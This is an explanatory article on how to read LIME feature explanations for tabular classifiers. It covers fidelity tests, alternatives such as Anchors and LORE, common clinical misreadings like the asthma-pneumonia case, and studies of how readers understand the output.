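W is the acceptable margin on either side of the coefficient at 95% confidence, s² is the surrogate's weighted squared error per row, and π̄ is the average weight. The user estimates s² and π̄ from a small first sample. For a margin of 0.01 in the invented example, the formula gives about 8,300 rows. The correct number is closer to 10,500, because the formula is based on each entry having a 50% chance of being 1, and with quartile intervals the chance is only 25%.

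The intervals cover only the uncertainty from random sampling. Slack and colleagues prove that the intervals shrink toward zero width as the number of sampled rows grows, while the error from describing a non-linear classifier with a linear model remains. BayesLIME reports that error separately. A narrow interval around −0.07 therefore means only that another run would give nearly the same number.

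A later test suggests that the intervals can also be too narrow. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Local Model Explanations Without Model Access* (2023), BayesLIME's intervals contained the true value at most 80% of the time unless they were impractically wide. However, BayesLIME could not make new queries to the model in that test, although it relies on making as many as it needs.

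## How well the linear model matches the classifier

An explanation can be the same on every run and still describe the classifier badly. Researchers have several ways to test fidelity, which is how well an explanation matches the classifier, and an explanation can pass one test and fail another.

### The share of variation explained

LIME measures this fit with the local R², which was only 0.23 for the invented diabetes patient. It is often higher for real classifiers. For the random forest that Patel trained on census records, the median over 120 people was 0.545, so the typical linear model left a little under half of the variation in the forest's predictions unexplained. The R² was below 0.5 for 20.3% of the explanations. Patel got these results with LIME's default quartile intervals turned off, and the median rose to 0.620 with them on.

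The higher score with intervals reflects a better fit to a less detailed description of the predictions. Without intervals, the surrogate has to use a straight line to describe how the predicted probability changes with each year of age. With intervals, it only has to describe how people in one quarter of the age range differ, on average, from everyone else. A forest's predictions change in steps, which probably suits intervals, but the surrogate then treats everyone within a quarter as the same age. LIME also draws and weights its rows differently in the two modes, so the two scores aren't directly comparable.

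R² can also depend heavily on which interval the patient is in. Suppose a classifier uses only glucose and returns a risk of 0.70 above 140 and 0.10 otherwise, with 140 as the upper quartile. If we ignore the weights, R² is 1.00 for patients above 140, because their interval has the same cutoff as the classifier. For everyone else it is 0.11, because the samples outside their interval include both high and low risks. A straight line fitted to the glucose values would have an R² of about 0.54 for all patients if glucose followed a bell curve.

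R² can be low even when the surrogate's errors are small. If all of a classifier's predictions lie between 0.49 and 0.51, a surrogate that always returns 0.50 has an R² of about zero but is never off by more than 0.01. R² can also stay almost the same when the explanation changes. When Patel replaced exact ages with three broad groups, LIME's coefficient for age changed by more than chance would explain, but the median R² only went from 0.545 to 0.544. Patel concludes that R² should not be used to certify an explanation.

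Scores also differ between datasets and classifiers. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos explained neural networks with four hidden layers, and ordinary LIME's average R² ranged from 0.243 on images of handwritten digits to 0.886 on a table of diabetes progression. In a separate experiment, they added hidden layers one at a time and report that the linear model's R² often fell below 0.2 once the network had three or more. That is hard to reconcile with their main results, in which no dataset's average was that low, but the downward trend is plausible because deeper networks can produce more irregular predictions.

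### The gap on the patient's own record

A simpler check is to compare the surrogate's prediction for the patient with the classifier's. In the example, the surrogate predicts a risk of 0.41 and the classifier 0.70. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) made this comparison for neural networks trained on 16 public datasets, using ten records from each. The output of LIME's surrogate differed from the network's on all 160 records, though sometimes only slightly. On a scale from −1 to +1, the average gap ranged from 0.026 to 0.783 depending on the dataset. In 7 of the 80 classification tasks, the gap was larger than 1.0, which normally means that the surrogate favors a different class from the network.

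The setup was a harder test of LIME than ordinary use. The classifiers returned class labels instead of probabilities, so a small change to a row could flip the output from −1 to +1. The sampler also switched each interval on or off independently, so an artificial patient could have a glucose value in two intervals or in none.

A small gap alone is weak evidence that a surrogate explains a prediction, because a surrogate that returned 0.70 for every row would match the invented patient's prediction perfectly without explaining it. SHAP's numbers add up to the classifier's output by design, so Patel gives it no credit for its near-zero error on this check.

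### Removing the features ranked highest

If an explanation has found the features that a classifier relies on, taking them away should change the prediction. Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, applied this test to models that predict malnutrition levels in Madagascar from 83 features. They replaced the top-ranked features with their averages and calculated a score:

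score = 1 − |change in prediction| / original prediction

These are the average scores for a neural network and for XGBoost, a popular ensemble of decision trees:

| Classifier | Explanation | 3 features removed | 10 removed | 41 removed | 82 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | LIME | 0.622 | 0.621 | 0.621 | 0.620 |
| XGBoost | SHAP | 0.620 | 0.620 | 0.620 | 0.620 |
| Neural network | LIME | 0.984 | 0.957 | 0.773 | 0.734 |
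| Neural network | SHAP | 0.839 | 0.734 | 0.703 | 0.735 |

By the paper's formula, the score is 1 when removing features doesn't change the prediction at all, so a score near 1 implies that the removed features matter little. The paper interprets it the opposite way and counts LIME's 0.984 as a success. But removing LIME's top three features changed the neural network's prediction by less than 2%, while removing SHAP's top three changed it by 16%. This suggests that LIME missed the features that mattered most.

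XGBoost's flat scores are harder to interpret. Ralinirina and colleagues attribute them to overconfidence, arguing that the model's predictions are so close to 0 or 1 that they shift by a similar amount whichever features are removed. However, the scores would also be flat if the model relied on no more than three features and both methods had found them. Removing three features at random would help to decide between these explanations. If that changed the prediction just as much, the scores would be no evidence that the methods had ranked the features correctly.

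Averages are also a poor substitute for a missing feature. Suppose the average glucose in the invented table is 127.5 and the average BMI is 32. Replacing both of the patient's values with these averages leaves glucose above 126 and BMI above 30, so the classifier still returns 0.70. Neither feature would seem to matter, although the classifier uses only these two. The test can also understate a feature's importance when columns are closely related, because a classifier may get much the same information from another blood test when one is replaced.

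### Models with a known answer

The most direct test uses a classifier simple enough that researchers can work out the right explanation. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (Rahnama et al., 2021) uses logistic regression and naive Bayes. For both, the log odds (the logarithm of the ratio of the two classes' probabilities) are a sum with one term per feature. The researchers treat those terms as the true importance scores and measure how strongly the scores from LIME and SHAP correlate with them. One of their examples is a record from a diabetes dataset of Pima women.

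Even here, someone has to decide what "true importance" means. Take the earlier linear model, in which risk rises by 0.002 for every milligram per decilitre of glucose, and a patient with a glucose of 110:

| Comparison | Contribution of glucose |
|---|---|
| With a glucose of zero (coefficient × value) | +0.22 |
| With the average patient (SHAP) | −0.035 |
| With patients in the other three intervals (LIME) | −0.05 |

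All three numbers are correct for their own comparisons. A test that treated the first number as the only correct answer would penalize LIME and SHAP for comparing the patient with other patients. That comparison is arguably more useful than one with someone who has no glucose in their blood.

*How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* (2023) extends the approach to synthetic models in which features also interact. Every method's explanations got further from the known answer as the number of features and interactions grew, and SHAP's stayed closest. LIME failed to explain a substantial share of the models. Among the larger models, it could explain only the simpler ones, so its average error seemed to fall as features were added.

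A method that passes this kind of test can still fail on a more complicated classifier.

### Local sampling and bent lines

*Beyond Linear Surrogates* (Shrestha, Dubey and Liu, 2025) describes HF-LIME, which changes both the artificial rows and the surrogate. HF-LIME draws the rows from a ball around the patient by picking a random direction and then a distance, favouring short distances according to the kernel width. It then fits a surrogate made of hinges. A hinge such as max(0, glucose − 126) is zero up to 126 and rises in a straight line after that, so the surrogate can bend where the classifier does. The surrogate can also multiply hinges together to capture interactions.

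They measured the typical error in the predicted probability on 50,000 new rows around each instance. Here are the results for random forests at LIME's default kernel width, including LEMON, an earlier method that samples from the same ball but fits a linear surrogate:

| Dataset | LIME | LEMON | HF-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.247 | 0.100 | 0.062 |
| Liver disease | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.068 |
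| Breast cancer | 0.367 | 0.065 | 0.040 |

Across all five datasets, three classifiers and six kernel widths, HF-LIME's error was on average 64.8% lower than LIME's. LEMON's error was 47% lower than LIME's, so most of the improvement came from the sampling rather than the hinges. In a few cases HF-LIME had a higher error than LEMON, such as with the neural network on breast cancer data at the default width (0.287 against 0.228).

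The test rows came from the same kind of ball that LEMON and HF-LIME use for fitting, while LIME fits its surrogate to rows much further from the patient. The comparison is reasonable for anyone who wants an explanation that covers only very similar patients, but it gives little evidence of how well LIME describes the wider range of patients it samples.

HF-LIME does not produce LIME's interval lines. A surrogate that imitated the invented classifier might contain a term like max(0, glucose − 126) × max(0, BMI − 30), which few patients could interpret. HF-LIME can add up the hinge coefficients to give one number per feature, but this hides the bends that made the surrogate accurate. Under the paper's formula, the total also includes hinges that are zero for the patient, such as one that starts at a BMI of 35 when the patient's BMI is 31. Shrestha and colleagues consider hinge models about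 as interpretable as linear ones, but their experiments measured only error, not whether readers understood the output.

### Trees with soft splits

Bouyahia and Kalogeratos replace the linear surrogate with a neural decision tree. They first fit an ordinary decision tree to the artificial rows and convert it into a small neural network whose splits are gradual. If a split is at a glucose of 126, a patient with a glucose of 127 goes partly down both branches, instead of entirely down the branch for higher values as in an ordinary tree. Training then adjusts the thresholds and the values at the ends of the branches to match the classifier more closely.

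Their R² scores include GLIME, which keeps the linear surrogate but samples closer to the instance:

| Dataset | Linear LIME | Ordinary tree | Neural tree | GLIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.527 | 0.686 | 0.785 | 0.825 |
| Diabetes progression | 0.886 | 0.562 | 0.920 | 0.907 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.243 | 0.440 | 0.577 | 0.510 |
| California house prices | 0.297 | 0.890 | 0.960 | 0.465 |
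| Ames house prices | 0.865 | 0.506 | 0.713 | 0.913 |

The neural tree beat the linear surrogate on seven of the eight datasets, losing only on the Ames house prices. GLIME beat it on two. GLIME's lead over ordinary LIME is surprising, because Khadka and colleagues had found identical averages for the two methods. The benefit of better sampling evidently depends on the data, the classifier and the test method.

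On the California data, an ordinary tree already achieved most of the gain. A small ordinary tree is easy to follow, because each patient takes one path through a series of yes/no questions. A soft tree blends the results of several paths, so the path a reader traces gives only part of the prediction. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos say the rules are still readable, but they didn't test this with readers either.

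The neural tree was also less stable on some datasets. On the digits dataset, the similarity between repeated runs was 0.816, compared with 0.980 for the linear surrogate. The paper suggests that more variation gives a better chance of finding the most faithful explanation, but that would help only someone who ran the method several times and could tell which result was best.

### Fidelity over all rows and reliability on the chosen features

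Koriche and colleagues keep a short linear explanation but change what counts as a good one. They distinguish two kinds of error:

- **Fidelity error** is the average squared difference between the surrogate and the classifier over the whole neighbourhood.
- **Relevance error** measures how much the classifier's answers differ from the patient's among rows that match the patient on the features in the explanation.

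In their example, an explanation attributes a loan applicant's approval to a high income and a low debt ratio. If the model would reject 2% of random applicants who also meet both conditions, the relevance error is 0.02.

Two invented patients show why the distinction matters. Both have a glucose of 150 and a predicted risk of 0.70, but one has a BMI of 31 and the other a BMI of 40:

| BMI | Intervals in the two main rule lines | Local R² | Matching artificial patients with a risk of 0.70 |
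|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | glucose > 140, BMI 27 to 32 | 0.23 | 40% |
| 40 | glucose > 140, BMI > 37 | 0.28 | 100% |

R² is low and nearly the same for both patients. Yet for the patient with a BMI of 40, the two intervals fully determine the prediction, while most people who fit the other patient's description get the low predicted risk of 0.10.

Minimizing the relevance error directly is computationally very hard. Koriche and colleagues therefore minimize the fidelity error, limiting the explanation to a few coefficients and requiring it to reproduce the classifier's output for the patient exactly. They prove that this also limits the relevance error. With five coefficients and their standard neighbourhood, the relevance error can be at most 4.79 times the fidelity error. The proof doesn't cover LIME, because LIME's surrogate doesn't have to match the classifier on the patient's record.

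On heart disease data, LIME and the new method had the same fidelity error, 0.162. LIME's relevance error was 0.124, compared with 0.070 for the new method, so the network's answer changed for about 12% of matching rows instead of 7%. LIME was worse on 15 of the 16 datasets and tied on the other, with an error typically 1.3 times as large. Giving LIME up to 100,000 rows didn't help. The averages come from only ten records per dataset and vary widely, but they consistently favor the new method. The new method was designed to do well on this measure, and the results depend on the same unusual sampler and label-only classifiers as the gap test.

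This approach reduces readability the least, since the output is still a short list of signed numbers. But the list can include conditions that the person does not meet, whereas every interval in LIME's output is true of the person. An unmet condition contributes with the opposite sign to its coefficient. In one of the paper's examples, an applicant gets an interest rate of 8%. The coefficient for a credit history of at least ten years is −0.11, but this applicant's history is shorter, so it adds 11 percentage points. A low debt ratio subtracts 3 points. Readers would need to see these final contributions, not the raw coefficients.

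### Different answers for the same patient

Nobody knows the right explanation on real medical data, so researchers often compare methods or models with one another. Alalawi (2026), in *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification*, trained five models on 615 records with 12 features and compared the top five features from SHAP and LIME. The two lists shared one to four features, with an average of 3.35.

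Two lists of five features picked at random from the same 12 would share 2.1 features on average. They would share at least three about 31% of the time and at least four about 5% of the time, so an overlap of three is weak evidence of agreement. Alalawi averaged the SHAP values over 50 patients and all four disease stages, whereas each LIME list explained one stage for one patient, so some disagreement would be expected even if both methods worked perfectly.

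The signs of LIME's coefficients also differed between models. For the same patient with cirrhosis, the liver enzyme GGT counted towards cirrhosis in the random forest, LightGBM and the support vector machine, but against it in logistic regression and XGBoost. Bilirubin counted towards cirrhosis in the three tree-based models (random forest, LightGBM and XGBoost) and against it in the support vector machine. All five models had an accuracy of 94% or 95%, but this is weak evidence of how well they identify cirrhosis, because the test set contained only six patients with the disease.

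Salih, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues (2023), in *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, found the same problem with heart attacks. They trained four models on data from 1,500 participants in the UK Biobank, a large health study, and used LIME to explain the predictions for one person:

| Feature | Counts towards a heart attack | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Alcohol consumption | Logistic regression, support vector machine | Decision tree, LightGBM |
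| Body mass index | LightGBM | The other three |
| Deprivation of the person's area | LightGBM | The other three |

The four models had similar accuracy, so accuracy is no basis for preferring one account of alcohol over another. LIME may have described each model correctly. When features are correlated, as most were in this study, models can use them differently and still make similar predictions. Some of the reversals may also come from LIME's random variation or its intervals, and comparing models can't separate these causes.

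### Whether agreement is evidence of correctness

Alalawi most emphasizes cholinesterase, an enzyme made by the liver. Both SHAP and LIME ranked it among the top five features for cirrhosis in all three tree-based models. The two methods calculate their numbers differently, so a result they share is less likely to be a quirk of one of them. The result also makes medical sense, because cholinesterase falls as liver cells are lost.

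However, the three models are too similar to count as independent evidence. All are ensembles of decision trees trained on the same patients, and their SHAP rankings correlated at 0.92 to 0.96 with each other, but only at 0.52 to 0.64 with those of logistic regression and the support vector machine. In their usual forms, SHAP and LIME also both query the model on unrealistic combinations of correlated features, so they can agree because both contain the same error.

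Agreement on which features matter can also hide a disagreement about their direction. For the invented patient with a BMI of 31, the two methods give:

| Feature | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Glucose | +0.27 | +0.28 |
| BMI | −0.07 | +0.17 |

The two methods give BMI opposite signs, even though both rank glucose first and BMI second. A comparison of only their top two features would therefore show perfect agreement. Their glucose values are almost identical, but both are well below 0.60, the difference glucose makes for this patient, because both methods average over people with low BMIs.

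Disagreement about the same model is more useful because it shows where to check. Here, querying the model once more with this patient's BMI changed to 29 would show that their BMI raises the predicted risk, as SHAP's plus sign suggests.

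## What a rule does and does not say about the patient and the model

The invented patient has a glucose of 150, a BMI of 31 and a predicted diabetes risk of 0.70. One of the lines that LIME prints for them is "27.00 < BMI <= 32.00: −0.07". Written out in full, it means:

> The classifier's average predicted risk was 7 percentage points lower for LIME's artificial patients with a BMI above 27 and up to 32 than for all its other artificial patients. These averages give slightly more weight to artificial patients who are similar to this patient.

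The two averages are 21% and 28%. The sentence does not describe real patients or the disease itself, and it does not explain why this patient's risk is 0.70. The common misreadings all overlook some part of its wording.

### Printed thresholds and real cut-offs

The numbers 27 and 32 are quartiles of BMI in the supplied table. The classifier's cut-off is 30, which is also the usual medical threshold for obesity, but 30 does not appear in LIME's output.

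Clinical papers sometimes take these borders for cut-offs. Huynh, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Development and Validation of Clinical Diagnostic Model for Girls*, trained a random forest to diagnose central precocious puberty, in which the brain starts puberty too early. One of its main inputs was the blood level of luteinizing hormone (LH) 30 minutes after a test injection. They write that LIME revealed "the cutoff for prediction by the model", and they compare the border in one label, 4.61 units per litre, with the usual clinical cut-off of 5.

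The paper doesn't state how LIME chose its intervals, but the borders look like quartiles. Another girl's explanation has a border at 25.06, about where the upper quartile should be, given the reported averages. If the researchers kept LIME's default settings, 4.61 is the lower quartile, which means only that about a quarter of the girls had an LH level of 4.61 or less.

A quartile also depends on who is in the table. About 85% of these girls had the condition. The Vietnamese girls without it had an average LH of about 2, so the lower quartile would probably be around 2 or less in a table with equal numbers of girls with and without the condition. The same forest would then seem to have a different cut-off.

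LIME's label is not evidence that the forest changes its prediction near an LH value of 5, although it may well do so, because the diagnosis depended partly on whether LH reached 5 during the same test. To find the cut-off for a particular girl, the researchers could have run the forest on copies of her record with LH values from 0 to 10 and noted where the prediction changed.

### Lines that look like if-then rules

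With LIME's weighting, 18% of the artificial patients with a BMI between 27 and 32 get the high risk, compared with 30% of those outside that interval. The BMI line does not mean that everyone in the interval has a low risk, since this patient has a BMI of 31 and a risk of 0.70. Nor does being in the interval lower any one patient's risk by 0.07, because this classifier only ever returns 0.10 or 0.70.

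The coefficients aren't portions of the predicted risk either, since even with the intercept they add up to 0.41, and the predicted risk is 0.70. Huynh and colleagues write that an LH level below 4.61 "contributed a 22% probability" to a negative prediction. The 22% is apparently a coefficient of 0.22, which is a difference between two average predictions, not a probability for any individual girl.

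They also report that three conditions together support the diagnosis "with a probability of 100%". That appears to be the forest's prediction for one girl. LIME doesn't show whether the forest would return 100% for every girl who meets the three conditions.

### Anchors: rules with a stated precision

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, introduced a method that does answer this kind of question. An anchor is a short list of conditions that the patient meets and that are almost enough on their own to settle the classifier's answer. It comes with two numbers:

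- **Precision** is the share of artificial rows meeting the conditions that the classifier puts in the same class as the patient.
- **Coverage** is the share of all rows that meet the conditions.

In symbols, for a rule r, a classifier f, a patient x and an artificial row z:

precision(r) = P( f(z) = f(x) | z meets r )

coverage(r) = P( z meets r )

*MAnchors* (2025) formally defines the goal as finding the rule with the highest coverage among those that are true of the patient and very probably reach a required precision. Checking every combination of conditions would take too long, so the early version of the method described in *Nothing Else Matters* (2016) adds one condition at a time. At each step it samples rows until it has identified, with high confidence, the condition that raises precision the most, and it stops when the rule is precise enough. Each added condition makes the rule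 harder to read and usually reduces its coverage.

Anchors works with classes, so suppose that a risk above 0.50 counts as "high risk". For the invented patient, some candidate rules are:

| Conditions for "high risk" | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| glucose > 140 | 60% | 25% |
| glucose > 140 and 27 < BMI <= 32 | 40% | 6% |
| glucose > 140 and BMI > 27 | 80% | 19% |
| glucose > 128 and BMI > 30 | 100% | 24% |

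Adding the patient's BMI interval to the glucose condition lowers the precision from 60% to 40%. The same effect gives the BMI line its minus sign in LIME.

With quartile borders, no rule for this patient gets above 80%, because no border separates a BMI of 31 from one of 29. The last rule in the table uses deciles, one of which happens to fall exactly at 30. With these finer intervals and the usual required precision of 95%, an Anchors-style rule for the patient would be:

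**IF glucose > 128 AND BMI > 30 THEN high risk (precision 1.00, coverage 0.24)**

This means that the classifier predicts the high risk for every artificial patient who meets both conditions, and that about a quarter of all the artificial patients meet them. However, the threshold of 128 still comes from the table, since the classifier's cut-off is 126. The Alan Turing Institute lists arbitrary thresholds among the method's limitations, along with the possibility that no rule is precise enough.

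*Anchors*, from the documentation of the Alibi software library, presents the anchor method as an answer to a weakness of LIME. LIME approximates the classifier with a linear model, which does not itself specify where it applies. An anchor's conditions define the cases it covers.

People can also misread anchors. *A Comparative Approach to Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (2021) explains a prediction of "Dead" for one health record with an anchor that has a single condition, "M Best = 1b", apparently a code for cancer that has spread. The anchor has a precision of 0.96 and a coverage of 0.22. This precision means that the model predicted death for 96% of the sampled records with that code, not that 96% of patients with that code die.

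A precise rule may also apply to few people. In tests reported in *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods* (2024), every anchor exceeded the required precision of 0.95. Coverage was relatively high for decision trees and random forests, but not for LightGBM, a more complex ensemble of trees.

### LORE: a rule and its alternatives

*Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018) describes LORE, a method that also gives conditions under which the prediction would be different. It has four steps:

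1. Generate artificial neighbours of the patient with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mixes and alters records. Some neighbours should get the same class as the patient and some a different one.
2. Fit a small decision tree to the classifier's answers.
3. Follow the patient's path through the tree. The conditions along it form the rule.
4. Find paths that lead to a different class with as few changed conditions as possible. These are the counterfactual rules.

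For the invented patient, the ideal result would be:

- Rule: if glucose > 126 and BMI > 30, then high risk.
- Counterfactual: if glucose <= 126, then low risk.
- Counterfactual: if BMI <= 30, then low risk.

A real run would give thresholds close to 126 and 30, because the tree has to place them between the values of the generated rows. They estimate the classifier's own cut-offs, which LIME's default intervals and the anchor above cannot do. *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018), from the group that developed LORE, describes LIME's explanations as harder to follow than rules from Anchors or LORE.

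The example favors LORE, though, because the invented classifier is itself a small tree. LORE's rules are only guaranteed to match the tree it fits, and that tree can differ from a more complicated classifier. Anyone relying on a counterfactual should therefore run the changed record through the classifier and check that the prediction changes.

### Changing a value in the record

LIME doesn't produce counterfactuals, but readers can easily take its coefficients for them. If an interval has a coefficient of +0.27, leaving it should apparently lower the risk by 0.27. For the invented patient, this fails every time:

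| Change to the record | Change expected from the line | New risk | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMI from 31 to 26 | +0.07 | 0.10 | −0.60 |
| Glucose from 150 to 135 | −0.27 | 0.70 | None |
| Glucose from 150 to 120 | −0.27 | 0.10 | −0.60 |

The BMI line even gets the direction wrong. A patient who took it as advice would conclude that losing weight raises their predicted risk.

Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Explainability Fact Sheets*, propose a standard form for describing explanation methods and fill it in for LIME. They note that LIME's explanations don't directly tell a person what to do, because they don't quantify a feature's effect in a way that could guide action.

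Even a correct counterfactual only describes how the classifier's output changes when the record changes. The classifier returns 0.10 if someone types in a BMI of 29 instead of 31, but we can't conclude from this that losing weight would lower this person's real risk of diabetes. That is a medical question.

### From prediction to cause

Sokol and Flach also state that LIME's explanations aren't causal. The pneumonia model that predicted a lower risk of death for asthmatic patients shows that overlooking this can be dangerous.

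Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, explains where the pattern came from. Doctors considered asthmatics with pneumonia to be at very high risk, so they treated them aggressively and often sent them to intensive care. People with a history of asthma also tend to seek care sooner.

The plan was to use the predictions to decide which patients could be treated outside hospital, according to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, AAAS's summary of a talk about the case. Sending asthmatics home because of their low predicted risk would remove the care that had kept that risk low.

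Suppose LIME had explained this model and printed "asthma=yes: −0.05". A reader could go from this line to a treatment decision in four steps:

1. The model gives lower risks to records with asthma.
2. In the hospitals' data, fewer pneumonia patients with asthma died.
3. Asthma protects people with pneumonia.
4. An asthmatic with pneumonia can safely stay at home.

The line supports only the first statement, and only as an average over artificial patients. The second is true, but checking it requires the data. The third and fourth are false. More artificial rows or a better surrogate wouldn't help, because the mistake is treating a pattern in past care as an effect of the disease.

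### Missing lines and other patients

A feature that isn't on the list can still determine the prediction. Suppose LIME explains the invented patient using a table of heavier people, with BMI quartiles of 27, 36 and 40. The patient's interval is now 27 to 36. If values are evenly spread, two thirds of the artificial patients in this interval have a BMI above 30. The share outside it is also two thirds, because everyone in the two higher intervals is above 30 and nobody in the lowest is.

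The coefficient for BMI is therefore zero, apart from chance variation, even though the patient's high risk depends on BMI. If LIME prints five lines, BMI is as likely to be left out as any of the six features that the classifier ignores, and it will be missing from about 43% of runs.

Garreau and von Luxburg proved that patients in the same intervals get the same coefficients, apart from noise. Sokol and Flach are therefore too strict about the coefficients when they write that LIME's results for tables can't be generalized beyond the record they explain. But a line can carry over to patients for whom it is irrelevant. For example, no change in BMI could affect the prediction for someone with a glucose of 80.

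Extending a line to a whole population is riskier still. Huynh and colleagues illustrate LIME with four girls, two each from Vietnam and Taiwan, one with a positive prediction and one with a negative. They conclude that girls whose bone age was more than 2.13 years ahead of their real age were at high risk "in both populations". But their own table shows the opposite pattern for Taiwan, where bone age was on average 1.6 years ahead in girls with the condition and 1.8 years ahead in girls without it.

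### Plausible lists and wrong predictions

LIME doesn't use the patient's true outcome, so its list can't show whether a prediction is right. Two patients in the same intervals, one with diabetes and one without, get the same list. A list that agrees with medical knowledge can still seem to confirm the prediction.

The first line of the explanation for the invented patient, "glucose > 140.00: +0.27", would make sense to a doctor. But a glucose of 150 can be normal if the patient ate shortly before the blood test. The table has no column for the time of the last meal, so the predicted risk would still be 0.70 and the explanation would look just as convincing.

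In *An explainable artificial intelligence framework for ischemic heart disease prediction*, Cenitta, Arul and colleagues (2026) rely on this kind of agreement. They trained a random forest on a public dataset of 303 patients and explained it with SHAP and LIME. In LIME's chart for one patient whom the model predicted to have heart disease, "ca = 1.00" counted towards disease and "thal = normal" counted slightly against it. Here "ca" is the number of major blood vessels visible in an X-ray examination.

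The paper describes "thal" as a type of thalassemia, an inherited blood disorder. But the categories of "thal" are "normal", "fixed defect" and "reversible defect", which are results of a thallium scan of blood flow to the heart. The chart seems plausible under either description. A reader who finds a list convincing may therefore have misunderstood what one of its columns measures.

Cenitta and colleagues write that such charts help clinicians understand the reasoning behind each prediction and build their trust. They do not report how well LIME's surrogate matched the forest, for this patient or overall. According to the abstract, experts assessed the explanations, but the paper describes no such assessment and leaves evaluations with clinicians for future work. The researchers also acknowledge in the limitations section that the explanations "might not adequately represent the model's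 inherent decision-making process".

Papers commonly say that LIME offers insight into why a model makes a prediction. Chinnababu, Jayachandra and colleagues (2025) write this about their neural network in *Enhanced diabetes prediction using skip-gated recurrent unit with gradient clipping approach*. The paper includes five LIME charts but doesn't discuss any of their lines. Without that discussion and some measure of fit, a reader can't tell whether the charts support the claim.

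### Can a surrogate describe a model's reasoning?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that explanations of opaque models can't be completely faithful. If an explanation matched the model on every input, it would be equivalent to the model, and nobody would need the opaque version. Any simpler explanation must be wrong for some inputs, and it may rely on different features than the model does. For high-stakes decisions, Rudin therefore recommends models that people can read directly.

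The invented classifier makes two comparisons and returns the high risk if both are true. LIME's surrogate adds up eight coefficients and an intercept, and nobody could recover the two comparisons from them. If LIME's output doesn't describe how a classifier this simple makes its predictions, there is little basis for claiming that it describes how a random forest or a neural network does.

The defence of LIME is that a summary of a model's behaviour can be useful even if it doesn't describe the computation. Garreau and von Luxburg suggest that someone could have used LIME to explain a few of the pneumonia model's predictions and noticed that asthma lowered the predicted risk. Sokol and Flach likewise accept LIME as a tool for finding faults in a model, provided the user has enough background knowledge.

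This defence is stronger for tables than it may seem. Rudin's worry that an explanation may use different features from the model largely doesn't apply to LIME's default method, which gives any feature the classifier ignores a coefficient of zero, apart from chance variation. If a coefficient is clearly larger than the variation between runs, the classifier must be using that column for at least some of the artificial patients, even if the surrogate fits as badly as in the invented example. A clear coefficient for a patient's ID number would be good evidence of a fault.

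The absence of suspicious lines is much weaker evidence than their presence, because the list can omit a feature that matters. Developers can also build a model that gives harmless-looking predictions on the artificial rows LIME generates, to hide what it does with real ones. Even when the relevant line appears, it may be easy to overlook. Most pneumonia patients don't have asthma, so their explanations would contain a line such as "asthma=no: +0.05", which looks far less odd than one that shows asthma as protective.

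In the actual case, researchers found the problem because they had also trained a model made of readable rules, one of which linked asthma to lower risk. Caruana thought the neural network trained on the same data had probably learned this too, and worried that it had learned other bad patterns that did not appear in the rules. The neural networks were the most accurate models, but the researchers considered them too risky for patients and chose logistic regression instead. The case therefore supports Rudin's preference for readable models at least as much as it supports LIME.

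LIME is still useful, but only for finding things to check. A clinician can notice that a line makes no medical sense, and a data scientist can then run LIME again with more rows to rule out chance. For the asthma line, the next step would be to run the model on the same records with asthma switched on and off. If the predicted risk fell each time asthma was switched on, someone would still have to ask the hospitals how they had treated the patients with asthma.

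## How clinicians and lay readers understand LIME output

A clinician can question a strange line in a LIME explanation only if they read it correctly and notice that it is strange. Researchers have tested readers in three main ways: asking people to predict what a model will do, asking doctors whether they agree with an explanation, and comparing doctors' diagnoses before and after they see one. People can do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

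### Students predicting a neural network's answers

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether explanations help people predict a model's answers. Their 32 participants were trained undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Two people failed a screening test on how the explanation method worked. In the tabular part of the experiment, a small neural network predicted from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

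There were two tasks:

- **New records.** Participants studied 16 records with the network's predictions, then predicted its answers for up to 32 others. They studied the same 16 records again, now with explanations, and repeated the predictions.
- **Altered records.** Participants saw a record, the network's prediction and a copy of the record with one to three values changed. They predicted the network's answer for the copy, first without an explanation of the original prediction and then with one.

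The network was wrong about half of the people in the test, so guessing a person's real income didn't help. Before seeing explanations, participants predicted the network's answers correctly 70.74% of the time on average. The explanations changed their accuracy as follows:

| Explanation | Change in percentage points | p-value | Average rating (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +11.25 | .014 | 5.36 |
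| Path to the opposite prediction | +5.27 | .271 | 4.61 |
| Anchors | +5.01 | .234 | 4.99 |
| Similar known case | +1.68 | .711 | 4.20 |
| All four combined | +0.33 | .952 | 5.10 |

Only LIME's gain was statistically significant. Anchors, which gives a short rule with a stated precision, may also have helped, but the experiment was too small to tell.

LIME's result is also uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 20 points, and the result comes from 179 answers, possibly from as few as three people. The researchers also tested the same five methods on film reviews, where LIME's gain was only 1 point. If none of the ten combinations of method and data type had an effect, there would be roughly a 13% chance of at least one p-value as low as .014. Practice is a less likely cause of the gain, because the other groups also answered the same questions twice and improved less.

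The students had more information than LIME's standard output provides. Besides five features with their coefficients, they saw the intercept, the sum of the coefficients and the surrogate's prediction. They could use these numbers to work out how a change to the record should affect the prediction. Suppose the surrogate predicts 0.62 for a high income and "married" has a coefficient of +0.30. Changing "married" to "single" lowers the surrogate's prediction to 0.32, so a student would expect the network to change its classification. Someone who sees only the coefficient can't do this calculation.

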